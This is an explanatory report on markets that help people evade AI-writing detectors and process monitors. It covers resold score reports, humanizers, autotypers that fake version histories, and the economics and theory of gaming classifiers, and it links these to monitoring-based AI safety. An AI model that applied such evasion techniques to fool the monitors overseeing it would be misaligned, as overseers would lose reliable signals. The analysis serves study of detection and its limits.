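# Evasion markets around AI detection and monitoring tools

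## What is an evasion market, and what does it sell?

An evasion market is the trade in goods and services that people buy to avoid being flagged by automated checks. These markets form around institutions that act on the results of imperfect tools: universities that screen essays for AI writing, mail providers that filter spam, platforms that look for fake accounts, and advertisers that want to pay only for human clicks.

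*Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026), by two lecturers in English in Hong Kong, describes a small example. For a few dollars, a student buys a report from the same proprietary tool that the university uses, reads the AI-likelihood score, and edits the essay before submitting it through the official system. Some students pay several times for one assignment, editing until the score drops to a level they consider safe. The sellers advertise on ordinary e-commerce sites, offer single reports, bulk purchases and monthly subscriptions, and often raise their prices when final essays are due. Moorhouse and Jia do not know how the sellers get access to tools meant only for institutions. They also cannot estimate the size of the market, but the number of vendors and their own conversations with students and colleagues suggest to them that the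 practice is becoming common.

### Detectors and their errors

A detector is a tool that scores an item (a text, image, message, click or account) for a property such as being made by AI. A monitor is a detector that runs continuously on the behaviour of users or of an AI system. Monitoring-based AI safety means reducing AI risk by watching users, outputs or model behaviour and acting on what a monitor flags. Monitors produce false positives and false negatives, as essay checkers do, so the record of people paying to get past other detectors is relevant to how far anyone can rely on this approach.

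*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an audit of four AI-text detectors, describes how a detector's two error rates are related. The detector gives each text a score, which is higher when AI is more likely to have written it, and flags texts that score above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many false accusations to accept in order to catch more AI-written text.

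Several parties may set the threshold. According to the University at Buffalo's *Turnitin Similarity and AI Detection Reports and PeerMark*, Turnitin, a company whose software checks student work for plagiarism and AI writing, reports an AI score only if its detector finds AI use in at least 20 percent of a document. Instructors at Buffalo decide which scores above 20 percent deserve a closer look. Some universities, according to Moorhouse and Jia, set an explicit score above which disciplinary action may follow, which also gives a student who has bought a report a number to stay under.

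Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. The detector flags 90 percent of the AI-written essays, which is 900, and misses the other 100. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,000 human-written essays, which is 90. About 9 percent of the 990 flagged essays therefore come from innocent students, even though the false-positive rate is 1 percent.

The innocent share depends heavily on how common AI writing is. If *p* is the share of essays that AI wrote, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then the innocent share of all flags is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. The same detector gives these results at three values of *p*:

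| AI-written essays in 10,000 | Correct flags | Missed | False flags | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 10 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 100 | 90 | 9% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 500 | 50 | 1% |

A weaker detector does much worse when AI writing is rare. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers a detector that catches 95 percent of AI essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If AI wrote only 1 percent of 10,000 essays, the detector would flag about 590, of which 95 would be correct.

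Real rates of AI use can be well above 10 percent. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, over nearly 7,500 applications to one American master's programme. In the 2025 cycle, 56 percent of applicants sent at least one essay that the detector classed, with high confidence, as mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade generative AI. The share of essays flagged was lower, because each applicant wrote five. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three cycles before ChatGPT was available. This is good evidence that its false-positive rate is low for this group of writers, and it suggests that most of the later flags are correct.

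The false-positive rate, 1 percent in the worked example, also varies with the detector, its threshold and the kind of writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers of English had written before ChatGPT. The false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent on the same documents. Most of the worst performers were simple research tools that measure how predictable each word is, which a university would be unlikely to buy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found far better results for two commercial products on comparable material. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

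### What a detector has to go on

A detector can look for four kinds of evidence: the style of the item, a watermark inside it, metadata attached to it, or behaviour over time.

A detector that has only the text must judge it by style, and it can be wrong because some people write the way AI models do. Schnell expresses this limit using total variation distance (TV), which is 0 when human and AI writing follow the same distribution and 1 when no text could come from both. If human and AI texts are equally common, even the best possible detector has an error rate of ½(1 − TV). Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that students write differently from one another and that the university does not know how each of them writes. If a fraction π of students write within distance δ of AI output, any detector that sees only one finished text and catches a share β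 of AI essays must have an average false-positive rate of at least π(β − δ). For example, if 10 percent of students write within 0.05 of AI output and the detector catches 80 percent of AI essays, the minimum rate is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5 percent.

Garland chose those numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The same inequality also implies that wherever a tool catches nearly all AI text and flags almost no human text, the two hardly overlap. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram came close to this on a sample of news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. How much the overlap matters for a given class of students still has to be measured.

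A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator puts into its output and that a key holder can test for. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark used by its Claude models as a way to determine how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text. Involvement can be slight, so the evidence is fallible even when the test works. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark even if Claude only tidied or translated it.

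Metadata is attached to a file rather than embedded in its words or picture. The main form is the content credential, a signed record of how the file was made that follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Schnell notes that a valid signature does not show that the recorded history is true or complete. A file without a credential could have come from anywhere.

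Monitoring tools can track behaviour over time, such as the version history of a document, the rhythm of clicks on an advertisement or the pattern of requests from an account. If a thousand words appear in a document all at once, a student may have pasted in a chatbot's answer. But software can imitate a person drafting slowly, and an honest student who writes in one program and pastes into another leaves the same trace as one who pastes from a chatbot.

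### Five kinds of product

The simplest product is content that the seller has altered so that a detector gives it a lower score. Humanizer services, for example, rewrite text so that AI detectors score it as human.

Score access, the product in the Hong Kong case, lets buyers see a detector's score for their own work before it counts, so they know when to stop editing. The seller does not change the essay. Students will pay for this because institutions often don't show them the score. According to the staff instructions in West Texas A&M University's *Detecting AI Writing Using Turnitin*, students cannot view the AI score of their own submission. The trade is some years old. The PIE News, which covers international education, found sellers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao offering Turnitin plagiarism reports for eight yuan, then about 92 pence. Buyers had used the four most popular services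 more than 10,000 times, and many sellers said they could check for AI writing too.

Turnitin replied that the sellers could not accurately perform the service they claimed and that a real check needs an active licence. Thomas Lancaster, a specialist in contract cheating at Imperial College London, thought, based on the adverts, that the sellers had access to somebody's licensed account. If he is right, buyers got the genuine reports they paid for. Turnitin also objected that knowing a score is different from making a text undetectable. That is true, but a student could use repeated checks to edit a text until it is no longer flagged.

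Other sellers offer fake evidence of honest work. An autotyper is a program that types finished text into a document slowly, so that the document's version history looks like human drafting. Some autotypers add typos, deletions and revisions, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Autotypers don't change the essay's style, so a student who faces both a style detector and a version history check may also want a humanizer. Some apps combine both tools.

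People borrow or buy identities when their problem is the account rather than any single piece of content. Banning a spammer achieves little if the spammer can open another account at once. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of daily prices, by country, for fake account verifications on more than 500 platforms. Much of the supply comes from SIM farms, which use large stocks of SIM cards to mass-produce accounts. Euronews (2025) reported that the cheapest verifications cost about 8 cents.

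Finally, sellers offer guarantees, usually as an add-on to another product or service. Karr and colleagues record one from Undetectable AI, a humanizer, whose pricing page promises to refund the cost of a rewrite if a detector flags the result as not human. The refund covers only the fee, not the failed course or misconduct hearing that the buyer fears. Sellers of score reports make promises that are even harder to enforce. Many assure students that the integrity system will not archive the uploaded draft, because an archived draft would make the final essay look like plagiarism. Moorhouse and Jia found complaints from customers who said this had happened to them and who had no recourse.

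### Three groups of buyers

The obvious customers are people who have used AI where the rules forbid it and want to hide it. The admissions study gives an idea of how many potential buyers there may be, since more than half of the 2025 applicants appear to have broken a rule they had signed. It does not show how many paid for help hiding this, and they had little reason to pay, because the programme was not running submitted essays through a detector.

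Innocent people who fear a false flag also buy evasion tools. Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) carries an NPR report about a Maryland student whose mother had to meet her teachers over accusations that AI had done some of her schoolwork. Many more students hear stories like this than are wrongly flagged themselves. In the worked example, the detector wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 honest writers, but all of them are at risk and none can tell beforehand who will be flagged. The Star's report says that honest students are often willing to pay for premium tools for this reason.

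Some people fall between these two groups because their permitted use of AI might trigger a flag. A university may allow AI help with grammar and clarity, which matters most to people writing in a second language, and then run a detector that cannot distinguish such help from ghostwriting. Karr and colleagues tested this by having a language model revise published abstracts without seeing the rest of the paper. For papers from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64 percent of the revised abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38 percent, though neither had flagged any of the originals. For papers from 2023 to 2025, they flagged 80 and 49 percent of the revised abstracts, respectively. The test probably overstates the risk to people who use AI only to correct grammar, because the prompt told the model to rewrite the abstract to "sound better and more human-like". Karr and colleagues describe this as closer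 to light rewriting than to proofreading.

Which group a buyer belongs to depends on the local rules as much as on the text. An AI-polished essay breaks the rules of the master's programme in the admissions study but may be acceptable at another university, even though a detector would score it the same at both. Sellers don't need to ask which group a buyer is in, because the same rewrite or score report suits all three. So a university that learns of such a purchase still doesn't know whether the student did anything wrong in writing the essay.

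## Why does an unreliable detector create paying customers?

People pay to evade a detector when being flagged would harm them and they can make a flag less likely. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on AI in scholarly publishing, makes the general point that people start working around a defence once someone acts on its results. If a university collected AI scores but ignored them, students would have no reason to pay for help evading the detector.

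### What a buyer gains

Let *S* be the loss that a person expects from a flag, *d* the chance of a flag without evasion and *d′* the chance with it. Evasion is then worth

*S* × (*d* − *d′*)

to that person, who should be willing to spend up to this amount in money, time and trouble. *S* is usually smaller than the full punishment, because a hearing may clear the student. It is the punishment multiplied by the chance that it follows a flag, plus the cost of going through the hearing.

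The formula gives zero for a useless detector. If the detector flags nobody, *d* and *d′* are both zero, and if it flags people at random, changing the text does not change the odds. The formula also gives zero for a detector that nobody can evade, because *d′* then equals *d*. Demand peaks somewhere in between. As an illustration, suppose that a detector is as good at stopping evasion as it is at catching unaltered AI text, so that *d′* = *d*². With a loss of $2,000, the value of evasion to someone who has used AI is:

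| Chance of a flag without evasion | Chance with evasion | Value of evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $0 |
| 10% | 1% | $180 |
| 50% | 25% | $500 |
| 90% | 81% | $180 |
| 100% | 100% | $0 |

Real detectors do not have to follow this pattern, because catching unaltered text and resisting evasion are separate abilities. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still missed few AI texts after the humanizer StealthGPT had altered them, while OriginalityAI and GPTZero were susceptible to it. The most profitable detector for sellers of evasion tools is one that catches nearly all unaltered AI text but is easy to evade. If evasion cuts the risk of being caught from 90 percent to 5 percent, it is worth $1,700. A company that improves its detector only on unaltered text may therefore increase the demand for evasion.

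Evasion tools are worth much more to rule-breakers than to honest writers. For a student who has used AI against the rules and would lose $2,000 if flagged, a tool that lowers the risk of a flag from 60 percent to 20 percent is worth $2,000 × 0.40, or $800. For an honest writer who faces the same loss but whose risk falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, it is worth $2,000 × 0.008, or $16. That is still close to the monthly price of some humanizers, and a subscription covers every essay the student writes that month.

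### Fear and the honest buyer

The $16 figure is based on a false-positive rate of 1 percent, but honest writers can't know the rate, so they decide whether to buy based on the risk they imagine. According to Moorhouse and Jia, students often share false positives on social media, and many will have heard that a detector flagged the US Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. A student who thinks the risk is 10 percent, and that evasion would cut it to 2 percent, will value evasion at $160.

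Surveys suggest that this fear is common. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,373 UK students for Studiosity, a student support company. Of all respondents, 52 percent named "being accused of cheating when I did nothing wrong" as a cause of stress. Among students who used AI, 75 percent reported significant stress about a wrongful flag. Students who had used AI only a few times were more likely to worry about accusations than regular users, so the fear does not simply rise with AI use. Times Higher Education's *AI 'double-edged sword' increases anxiety among students* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of more than 1,200 Australian students, which also found groundless accusations among their worries. Stressed students will not necessarily pay for help, but they are easier to sell to.

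Honest writers matter to sellers because there are so many of them. With the earlier worked example's 1,000 rule-breakers and 9,000 honest writers, evasion is worth a total of $800,000 to the rule-breakers and $144,000 to the honest writers. If every honest writer believed the risk was 10 percent, their total would rise to $1.44 million, so sellers can gain a lot by frightening honest students. Karr and colleagues note that Undetectable AI, the humanizer with the refund guarantee, also advertises its own AI detector, which it claims is more than 99 percent accurate. A student who gets an alarming score from the detector can buy the humanizer from the same company.

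### How evasion makes flags less reliable

Evasion also changes what a flag means for everyone who has not bought it. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 essays, students put some of the 1,000 AI-written ones through a humanizer, and that the detector catches only 5 percent of the rewritten essays instead of 90 percent:

| | No evasion | Half of AI essays rewritten | All AI essays rewritten |
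|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 475 | 50 |
| AI essays missed | 100 | 525 | 950 |
| False flags | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Innocent share of flags | 9% | 16% | 64% |

The 5 percent is realistic for at least one product, Undetectable AI. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96 percent of the AI texts it had rewritten, although results differ a lot between humanizers.

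The university might not notice the change. The false-positive rate is still 1 percent, so a test on essays known to be human-written would give the same result as before. When students rewrite half of the AI essays, the number of flags falls from 990 to 565, and administrators could take this as a sign that cheating has declined.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the rewritten essays, but it would also flag more honest writers. Suppose the new threshold catches 95 percent of the unaltered AI essays and 20 percent of the rewritten ones, and raises the false-positive rate to 3 percent. With half of the AI essays rewritten, the detector makes 575 correct flags and 270 false ones, so the share of flags that are false rises to 32 percent. Each honest writer is now three times as likely to be flagged. If evasion still removes four-fifths of that risk, its value to an honest writer rises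 from $16 to $48.

Purchases by honest writers can have the opposite effect. If half of them cut their risk of a false flag from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the number of false flags at the original threshold falls from 90 to 54, assuming the product works on human writing. But a humanizer is an AI tool, and Karr and colleagues' test of AI-revised abstracts suggests that using one on an honest essay could make a flag more likely. Writers who check the score and edit by hand avoid that risk.

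### Why it is easy to become a seller

Many institutions use the same few detectors, so a seller who gets around one of them can serve students at every institution that uses it. Suppose a humanizer costs $50,000 to develop and each customer pays $16. A university with its own detector and 500 interested students would bring in only $8,000, too little to justify developing the tool. If 40 universities with 500 interested students each share a detector, the potential revenue is $320,000. Each additional rewrite costs the seller almost nothing because it is done by software.

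The basic idea behind humanizers is also public. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, and attributes the "explosion" of such tools to a 2023 paper by Krishna and colleagues at Google Research, which found that a paraphrasing model could largely evade AI-text detectors while preserving the meaning of the text. Some humanizers target marketers who publish large numbers of AI-written blog posts and worry that search engines will detect them, so a seller can spread development costs over marketers as well as students.

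Access to a detector's scores helps both sellers and buyers. A seller can test a product against the real detector and find out quickly when an update has made it useless. A buyer can check several versions of an essay, and each one improves the odds of finding one that passes. If each version had an independent 20 percent chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one of three would pass is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Versions of the same essay will often be flagged together, so the real advantage is smaller, but a student who can check still does better than one who can't.

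Keeping the detector's workings secret gives only limited protection. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, point out that information may leak, and that outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its decisions. (A classifier is any program that sorts items into categories, and a detector with a threshold is one kind.)

### A product that buyers cannot judge

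Evasion services are often credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot judge their quality even after buying them. A student who buys a rewrite and hears nothing from the university does not know whether the rewrite worked or the original would have passed too.

Honest writers learn the least about whether a humanizer works. In the example above, 99 percent of them would avoid being flagged with a worthless product and 99.8 percent with a good one. An honest buyer who starts out thinking the product is equally likely to be good or worthless should raise the chance that it is good from 50 percent to only 50.2 percent after one essay passes. Rule-breakers learn faster because they would pass 40 percent of the time with a worthless product and 80 percent with a good one, so a single pass should raise their estimate from 50 to 67 percent. After several essays they may have a fair idea of whether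 the product works, as long as neither the detector nor the humanizer has changed.

When buyers cannot recognise quality, a seller has little reason to pay for it. A careful humanizer that costs more to run looks the same on a website as a cheap one, and both can promise undetectable text. Refund guarantees do not fully solve the problem. If a worthless product's customers were all honest writers, the seller would refund about 1 percent of them, since the others would not have been flagged anyway. The guarantee is expensive for a bad seller only if many customers are rule-breakers.

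Low quality can also mean damage to the text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), an audit of whether humanizers preserve facts, found that the two tools worst at evading detectors still altered facts in 55 and 45 percent of documents. Across all the tools, better evasion tended to go with less faithful rewriting, but the correlation (−0.46) was too uncertain to rule out no relationship. A buyer therefore cannot take heavy changes as a sign that the product works, or light ones as a sign that the facts are intact. Buyers who wrote the essay themselves can at least check it for new errors, but those who got it from a chatbot may not know the subject well enough to notice them.

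A genuine score report makes evasion easier to judge, because the buyer sees the result before submitting. But the buyer has to trust the report's seller, since the report could be fake or come from a different version of the detector.

### The theory of evasion

The demand formula derives from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from other uses of their time and resources. If an offence brings income *Y*, *p* is the probability of conviction and *f* is the punishment expressed in money, the expected utility is *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*). Raising either *p* or *f* lowers the expected utility and so reduces the number of offences. Because catching offenders is expensive, a government can get the same deterrence for less money by halving *p* and doubling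 *f*, if offenders are neutral towards risk.

In Becker's basic model, the probability of conviction depends on what the public spends on police and courts, and only offenders face punishment. An evasion market breaks both assumptions, since offenders can pay to lower the probability and innocent people also risk punishment. Harsher penalties then have the side effect of making evasion more valuable. If a university keeps the same detector but doubles the loss from a flag to $4,000, the value of evasion also doubles, to $1,600 for the rule-breaker and $32 for the honest writer.

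Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled a spammer who responds to the detector, altering a message only if getting it through is worth more than the alteration costs. They tested this on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages, using a simple filter that weighs the evidence from each word separately. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A filter that anticipated the additions missed only 93 and wrongly blocked no legitimate emails, while the original filter had blocked two.

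That recovery depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, the spammer expects an unprepared filter, and innocent senders never change their messages. Recovery was also less complete when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. The ordinary filter then missed 408 messages, and the prepared one still missed 164. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other in the word-adding version, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that attackers do not have perfect knowledge of a filter, and studied how attackers could learn enough to evade it.

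In Hardt and colleagues' game, a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" changes his data if the change costs less than he gains from acceptance. Everyone can do this, including people who deserve a good result. Their example is a school that admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents can then buy an attic full of unread books. The Jury must choose a rule that stays accurate after people respond to it.

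*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a numerical example. People have scores from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising one's score costs ⅓ per point. If the Jury accepts anyone who scores 52 or more, a person at 49 would have to pay 1 to get in and so gains nothing by trying. People at 50 and 51 can get in for less than 1, so they pay to move up. The Jury makes no mistakes, but some qualified people have had to spend money on gaming the test.

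In the same example, suppose a seller in an evasion market cuts the cost of raising a score to 1/30 per point. The Jury then has to raise the bar to 79 to keep out the person at 49, and every qualified person with a score from 50 to 78 now has to pay. If the cost falls to almost nothing, anyone can reach any score and no bar can separate the two groups. With essays, this gives honest students a reason to buy a product that they would not need if nobody else used it.

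Hardt and colleagues assume that the Jury knows the cost of each change. They found efficient, near-optimal rules for some types of cost, and their method beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was somewhat wrong. For costs in general, they proved that finding even an approximately optimal rule can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment would improve them. In practice, a university also does not know what its students pay for evasion, and the price can change within a term.

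People also differ in how well they can evade. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) distinguishes a person's natural behaviour from their "gaming ability", which determines how easily they can change what others see. As the stakes rise, observed behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural behaviour. The paper also shows that letting more observers see the data can make it less informative for those who already use it. If this applies to AI detection, each new university that acts on a detector's scores could make those scores less useful to other universities, because students have one more reason to manipulate them.

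A follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), expresses this as *x* = *η* + *mβγ*, where *x* is the observed score, *η* the natural score, *m* how easy the score is to manipulate, *β* how strongly the decision depends on the score, and *γ* the person's gaming ability. Suppose higher scores look more human and *m* is 1. An honest student has a natural score of 80 and no gaming ability, while a student who used AI has a natural score of 40 and a gaming ability of 50. If *β* is 1, the AI user's score rises to 90, above the honest student's. If *β* is 0.5, it rises only to 65, and the honest student still ranks higher.

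Frankel and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker should commit to relying less on the data than seems justified afterwards. The commitment is hard to keep, because once people manipulate the data less, it becomes more informative and the decision-maker is tempted to rely on it more. Braverman and Garg reach a similar result for random decisions. If a slightly better score raises the chance of acceptance only slightly, nobody finds it worth paying for. But once everyone submits honest data, the institution would make fewer mistakes with a strict cut-off, which would bring the gaming back. Random decisions may also be unacceptable, or even illegal, where people with identical records must get identical results.

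### Do detectors still deter?

An easily evaded detector can still discourage some cheating, because evasion takes money and effort and does not always work. For the rule-breaker in the earlier example, ignoring the small risk that honest students also face, cheating carries an expected loss of $1,200 (60 percent of $2,000) without evasion and $400 with it. If the product's price and the effort of using it add another $100, the total with evasion is $500. Students who value cheating at less than $500 are still better off doing their own work. Those who value it at between $500 and $1,200 would have stayed honest if evasion were unavailable, but now buy it and cheat. Those who value it at more than $1,200 would cheat either way, and evasion reduces their expected loss. How much deterrence remains depends on how many students are in each group, which would have to be measured.

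A detector can lead some writers to use more AI than they would have without one. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) prove that this happens under some conditions in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, which models writers who choose how much of a task to give to AI and how much to edit the result to avoid detection. One example is a writer whose own prose contains habits that the detector associates with AI. Without a detector, this writer avoids AI because it adds more of these habits, which make the text worse. Once there is a detector, the writer has to edit them out of any text, including text written without AI. Because that editing largely removes AI's main drawback, its other advantages may be enough to make it worth using.

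In the model, detection can increase some writers' AI use however severe the penalty, but it never does so if evasion is impossible. The proof shows only that such writers can exist, without indicating how common they are. It also assumes that writers know the exact threshold, which is more realistic for students who can buy score reports than for those who cannot.

Institutions may find it hard to tell from the texts alone whether deterrence is working. In the model, a detector never increases the feature it looks for, whether writers stop using AI or just edit its output. Jagadeesan and colleagues also examined computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2025, sampling 3,000 per month. Far more style words rose and then fell in frequency between late 2022 and 2025 than in any of eight earlier three-year periods. Writers may have learned to remove words that readers associate with AI, and newer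 models may also use those words less. The analysis cannot separate these explanations, and neither would mean that researchers were using less AI.

Trying to evade detection can also make people's work worse. Moorhouse and Jia say their students now revise mainly to lower an AI score, when revision used to be a chance to reconsider an argument or tighten the evidence. Some share prompts for making a paragraph look less AI-written, including by adding grammatical mistakes.

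## How did checks on student writing produce a trade in evasion?

### Before generative AI

Students paid to get past computer checks on their essays long before chatbots could write essays. From around 2000, universities adopted text-matching software, which compares an essay with a database of web pages, publications and earlier student work. Turnitin became the best-known product. These programs typically cut a document into short overlapping strings of words and look up each string in an index. A 20-word sentence contains 16 strings of five words. If a student copies the sentence whole, all 16 match. Changing one word in the middle breaks five of the matches, and rewording the whole sentence can break all of them. Commercial products allow for small changes, but they can still only flag an essay that resembles a source in the database.

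When the software does find a source, the evidence is strong. Drawing on a decade of building such tools, Goldbach (2026) writes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that nobody at a hearing could argue with a matched sentence and a publication date. An honest student could also answer the evidence, for instance by showing that the matched passage was a properly cited quotation.

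The software could not match text that had no recognisable source, and two kinds of seller supplied such text. The first offered paraphrasing tools, which automatically replace words and rearrange sentences. Rogerson and McCarthy heard about these tools from a student's casual remark. For *Using Internet Based Paraphrasing Tools* (2017), they ran part of a published article through two of them, and Turnitin did poorly at connecting the results with the original. A careful reader was more likely to notice the paraphrasing, because the tools often chose strange synonyms. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured Phrases*, found scientific papers that used "counterfeit consciousness" instead of "artificial intelligence".

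The second kind of seller was the essay mill, a business that writes essays to order. Because each essay is new, the database contains nothing like it. *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education and Is It Increasing?* (Newton, 2018) combined surveys of students going back to 1978. On average, 3.5 percent admitted to paying someone else to do their work, but in samples from 2014 onwards the figure was 15.7 percent. Many of the surveys used whichever students were easy to reach, so neither number is a reliable estimate for students in general. Text matching had become common before the rise, but essay mills had also moved online, and the surveys cannot show how much of the rise the software caused.

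Turnitin's owner also sold students a service called WriteCheck, since closed, which let them compare a draft with Turnitin's database before handing it in, without adding the draft to that database. The company presented this as a way to find missing citations, while critics accused it of helping both the teachers who check for plagiarism and the students who try to hide it. Both had a point, because the same report could help an honest student find a missing citation or a plagiarist find sentences that still needed rewording. WriteCheck was an official form of the score access that unofficial sellers now offer for AI scores.

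### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write a new essay in seconds, a service essay mills charged for. Because these essays weren't copied, text-matching software again had no source to match them to. Edward Tian, then a Princeton student, released the AI detector GPTZero in January 2023, and Turnitin added AI detection to its software that April.

The new detectors gave universities a weaker kind of evidence. According to Goldbach, the software can produce a number but doesn't show what it found or why it flagged the text. An accused student has no source to inspect and must show how the essay was written. The number is useful to sellers of evasion tools because they can promise to lower it.

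Humanizers are closely related to the older paraphrasing tools, which make a text less like a particular source, such as a book a student has copied from. A humanizer makes text copied from a chatbot less like the style of AI models in general. The same program may do both jobs.

Some teachers stopped relying on the finished text and began checking version histories, and autotypers appeared in response. Two examples appear in The Star's reprint of the New York Times investigation. Dripwriter advertises "believable typos and fixes" and keeps typing while the student is away. Duey.ai tells customers who are tired or out with friends that the document will look as if they wrote it. An autotyper is much easier to build than a humanizer because it does not have to judge or improve a text. A teenager made Typeflo, another autotyper. It was registered in the name of his father, a medical professor,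 who told the Times that he had not been fully aware of how his son promoted it on social media. The app and its accounts disappeared after the newspaper got in touch.

Detection companies have also begun recording the writing process. Grammarly, a writing assistant, offers Authorship, which analyses a document's version history for professors. GPTZero's Replay records a document keystroke by keystroke, according to The Next Web's *A Princeton grad’s $30M AI detector is selling to Superhuman*. These tools collect more detail than an ordinary version history, so an autotyper has more to imitate.

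Resellers of AI reports in Hong Kong brought back a service like WriteCheck without the detector company's approval. Moorhouse and Jia, two lecturers who described the market in June 2026, reported that students were increasingly asking them about AI scores in class. They attribute the market to high stakes combined with high uncertainty. Universities often do not explain clearly what a score means or how they will use it, they write, and buying a report removes some of that uncertainty.

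Sellers charge more during assessment periods, which is consistent with this account. A report that costs a few dollars in October is worth more to a student in the week a final essay is due, when there is little time to find an alternative. Higher prices might also reflect a shortage, if sellers depend on a few licensed accounts that can process only so many documents. Either way, the increases imply that sellers expect students to keep buying.

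### How large is the trade?

The best-known estimate of the humanizer market comes from Joseph Thibault, founder of the academic integrity software company Cursive. NBC News reported in January 2026 that he had tracked 43 humanizers, whose websites received a combined 33.9 million visits in October. Thibault has a commercial interest in the subject because Cursive sells a rival approach that verifies authorship from the way a person types. That is a reason to check his figure against other sources, though it does not make the figure wrong.

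The sites averaged about 790,000 visits each, but the traffic is probably very uneven. *Humanize*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, lists one humanizer with 2.9 million visits in December 2025, down from 4 million in November. It ranked third among the directory's humanizers in both months, so the top three had at least 12 million visits in November. If October was similar and the two counts cover the same sites, more than a third of all visits went to three companies.

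The number of visits overstates the number of customers. The same directory entry lists 1.6 million unique visits for December, or about 1.8 visits per visitor. At that ratio, Thibault's total would represent roughly 19 million visitors, with anyone who tried three humanizers counted three times. Some visitors were marketers, and some were teachers or journalists who wanted to see what the tools do. Many probably used a free version and left.

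Revenue is even less certain. Premium tools cost $10 to $20 a month, according to the Times investigation. If 1 percent of 19 million visitors paid $15, the sites would earn about $2.9 million a month, and if 5 percent paid, they would earn about $14 million. The traffic figures don't show what share of visitors pay, so they can't narrow this range. They also don't show how many essays students submitted after using a humanizer, or whether a teacher would have flagged those essays otherwise.

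In other ways the count is too low. It covers websites that specialise in humanizing, so it would probably miss the use of a humanizer built into a larger product. The menu on Grammarly's home page, *Free AI Writing Assistance*, lists an AI detector, an AI humanizer and a paraphrasing tool one after another. Grammarly's owner says it has 40 million daily users. If even a small share of them use the humanizer, the total could be substantially higher.

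Traffic to the humanizer in the directory fell 27.5 percent in December. The drop may be seasonal, since many universities finish teaching early that month and students on holiday have fewer essays to hand in. But the site could also have lost customers to a competitor, and comparing two months of traffic cannot distinguish between these explanations.

AI detection startups had also raised about $28 million since 2019, mostly after ChatGPT's release, according to figures from PitchBook, an investment data firm, cited in Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* Lichtenberg's *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'* (2026) describes GPTZero as a $30 million business. Schools and universities pay for part of this growth, and the Times investigation calls AI detection a significant expense for them.

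### How sellers appeal to students

In *Dramaturgies Of Deception*, Roe, Perkins and colleagues systematically searched for humanizer websites and catalogued 55, using criteria they had designed to assess how each site presented itself. They then closely analysed the words, images and design of three of the sites. They took their approach from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday social life to a theatrical performance in which people manage the impression they make on others.

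The sites offered similar functions, usually in free and paid versions. They rarely mentioned cheating when describing their products. They presented humanizing as a reasonable defence against surveillance and unreliable detectors, spoke vaguely of advanced technology, and implied that universities and well-known companies endorsed them. The detailed findings come from three deliberately chosen sites, so it is unclear how many of the other 52 use each tactic. Because the study examines advertising, it shows which reasons sellers think will appeal to customers, who may have other reasons.

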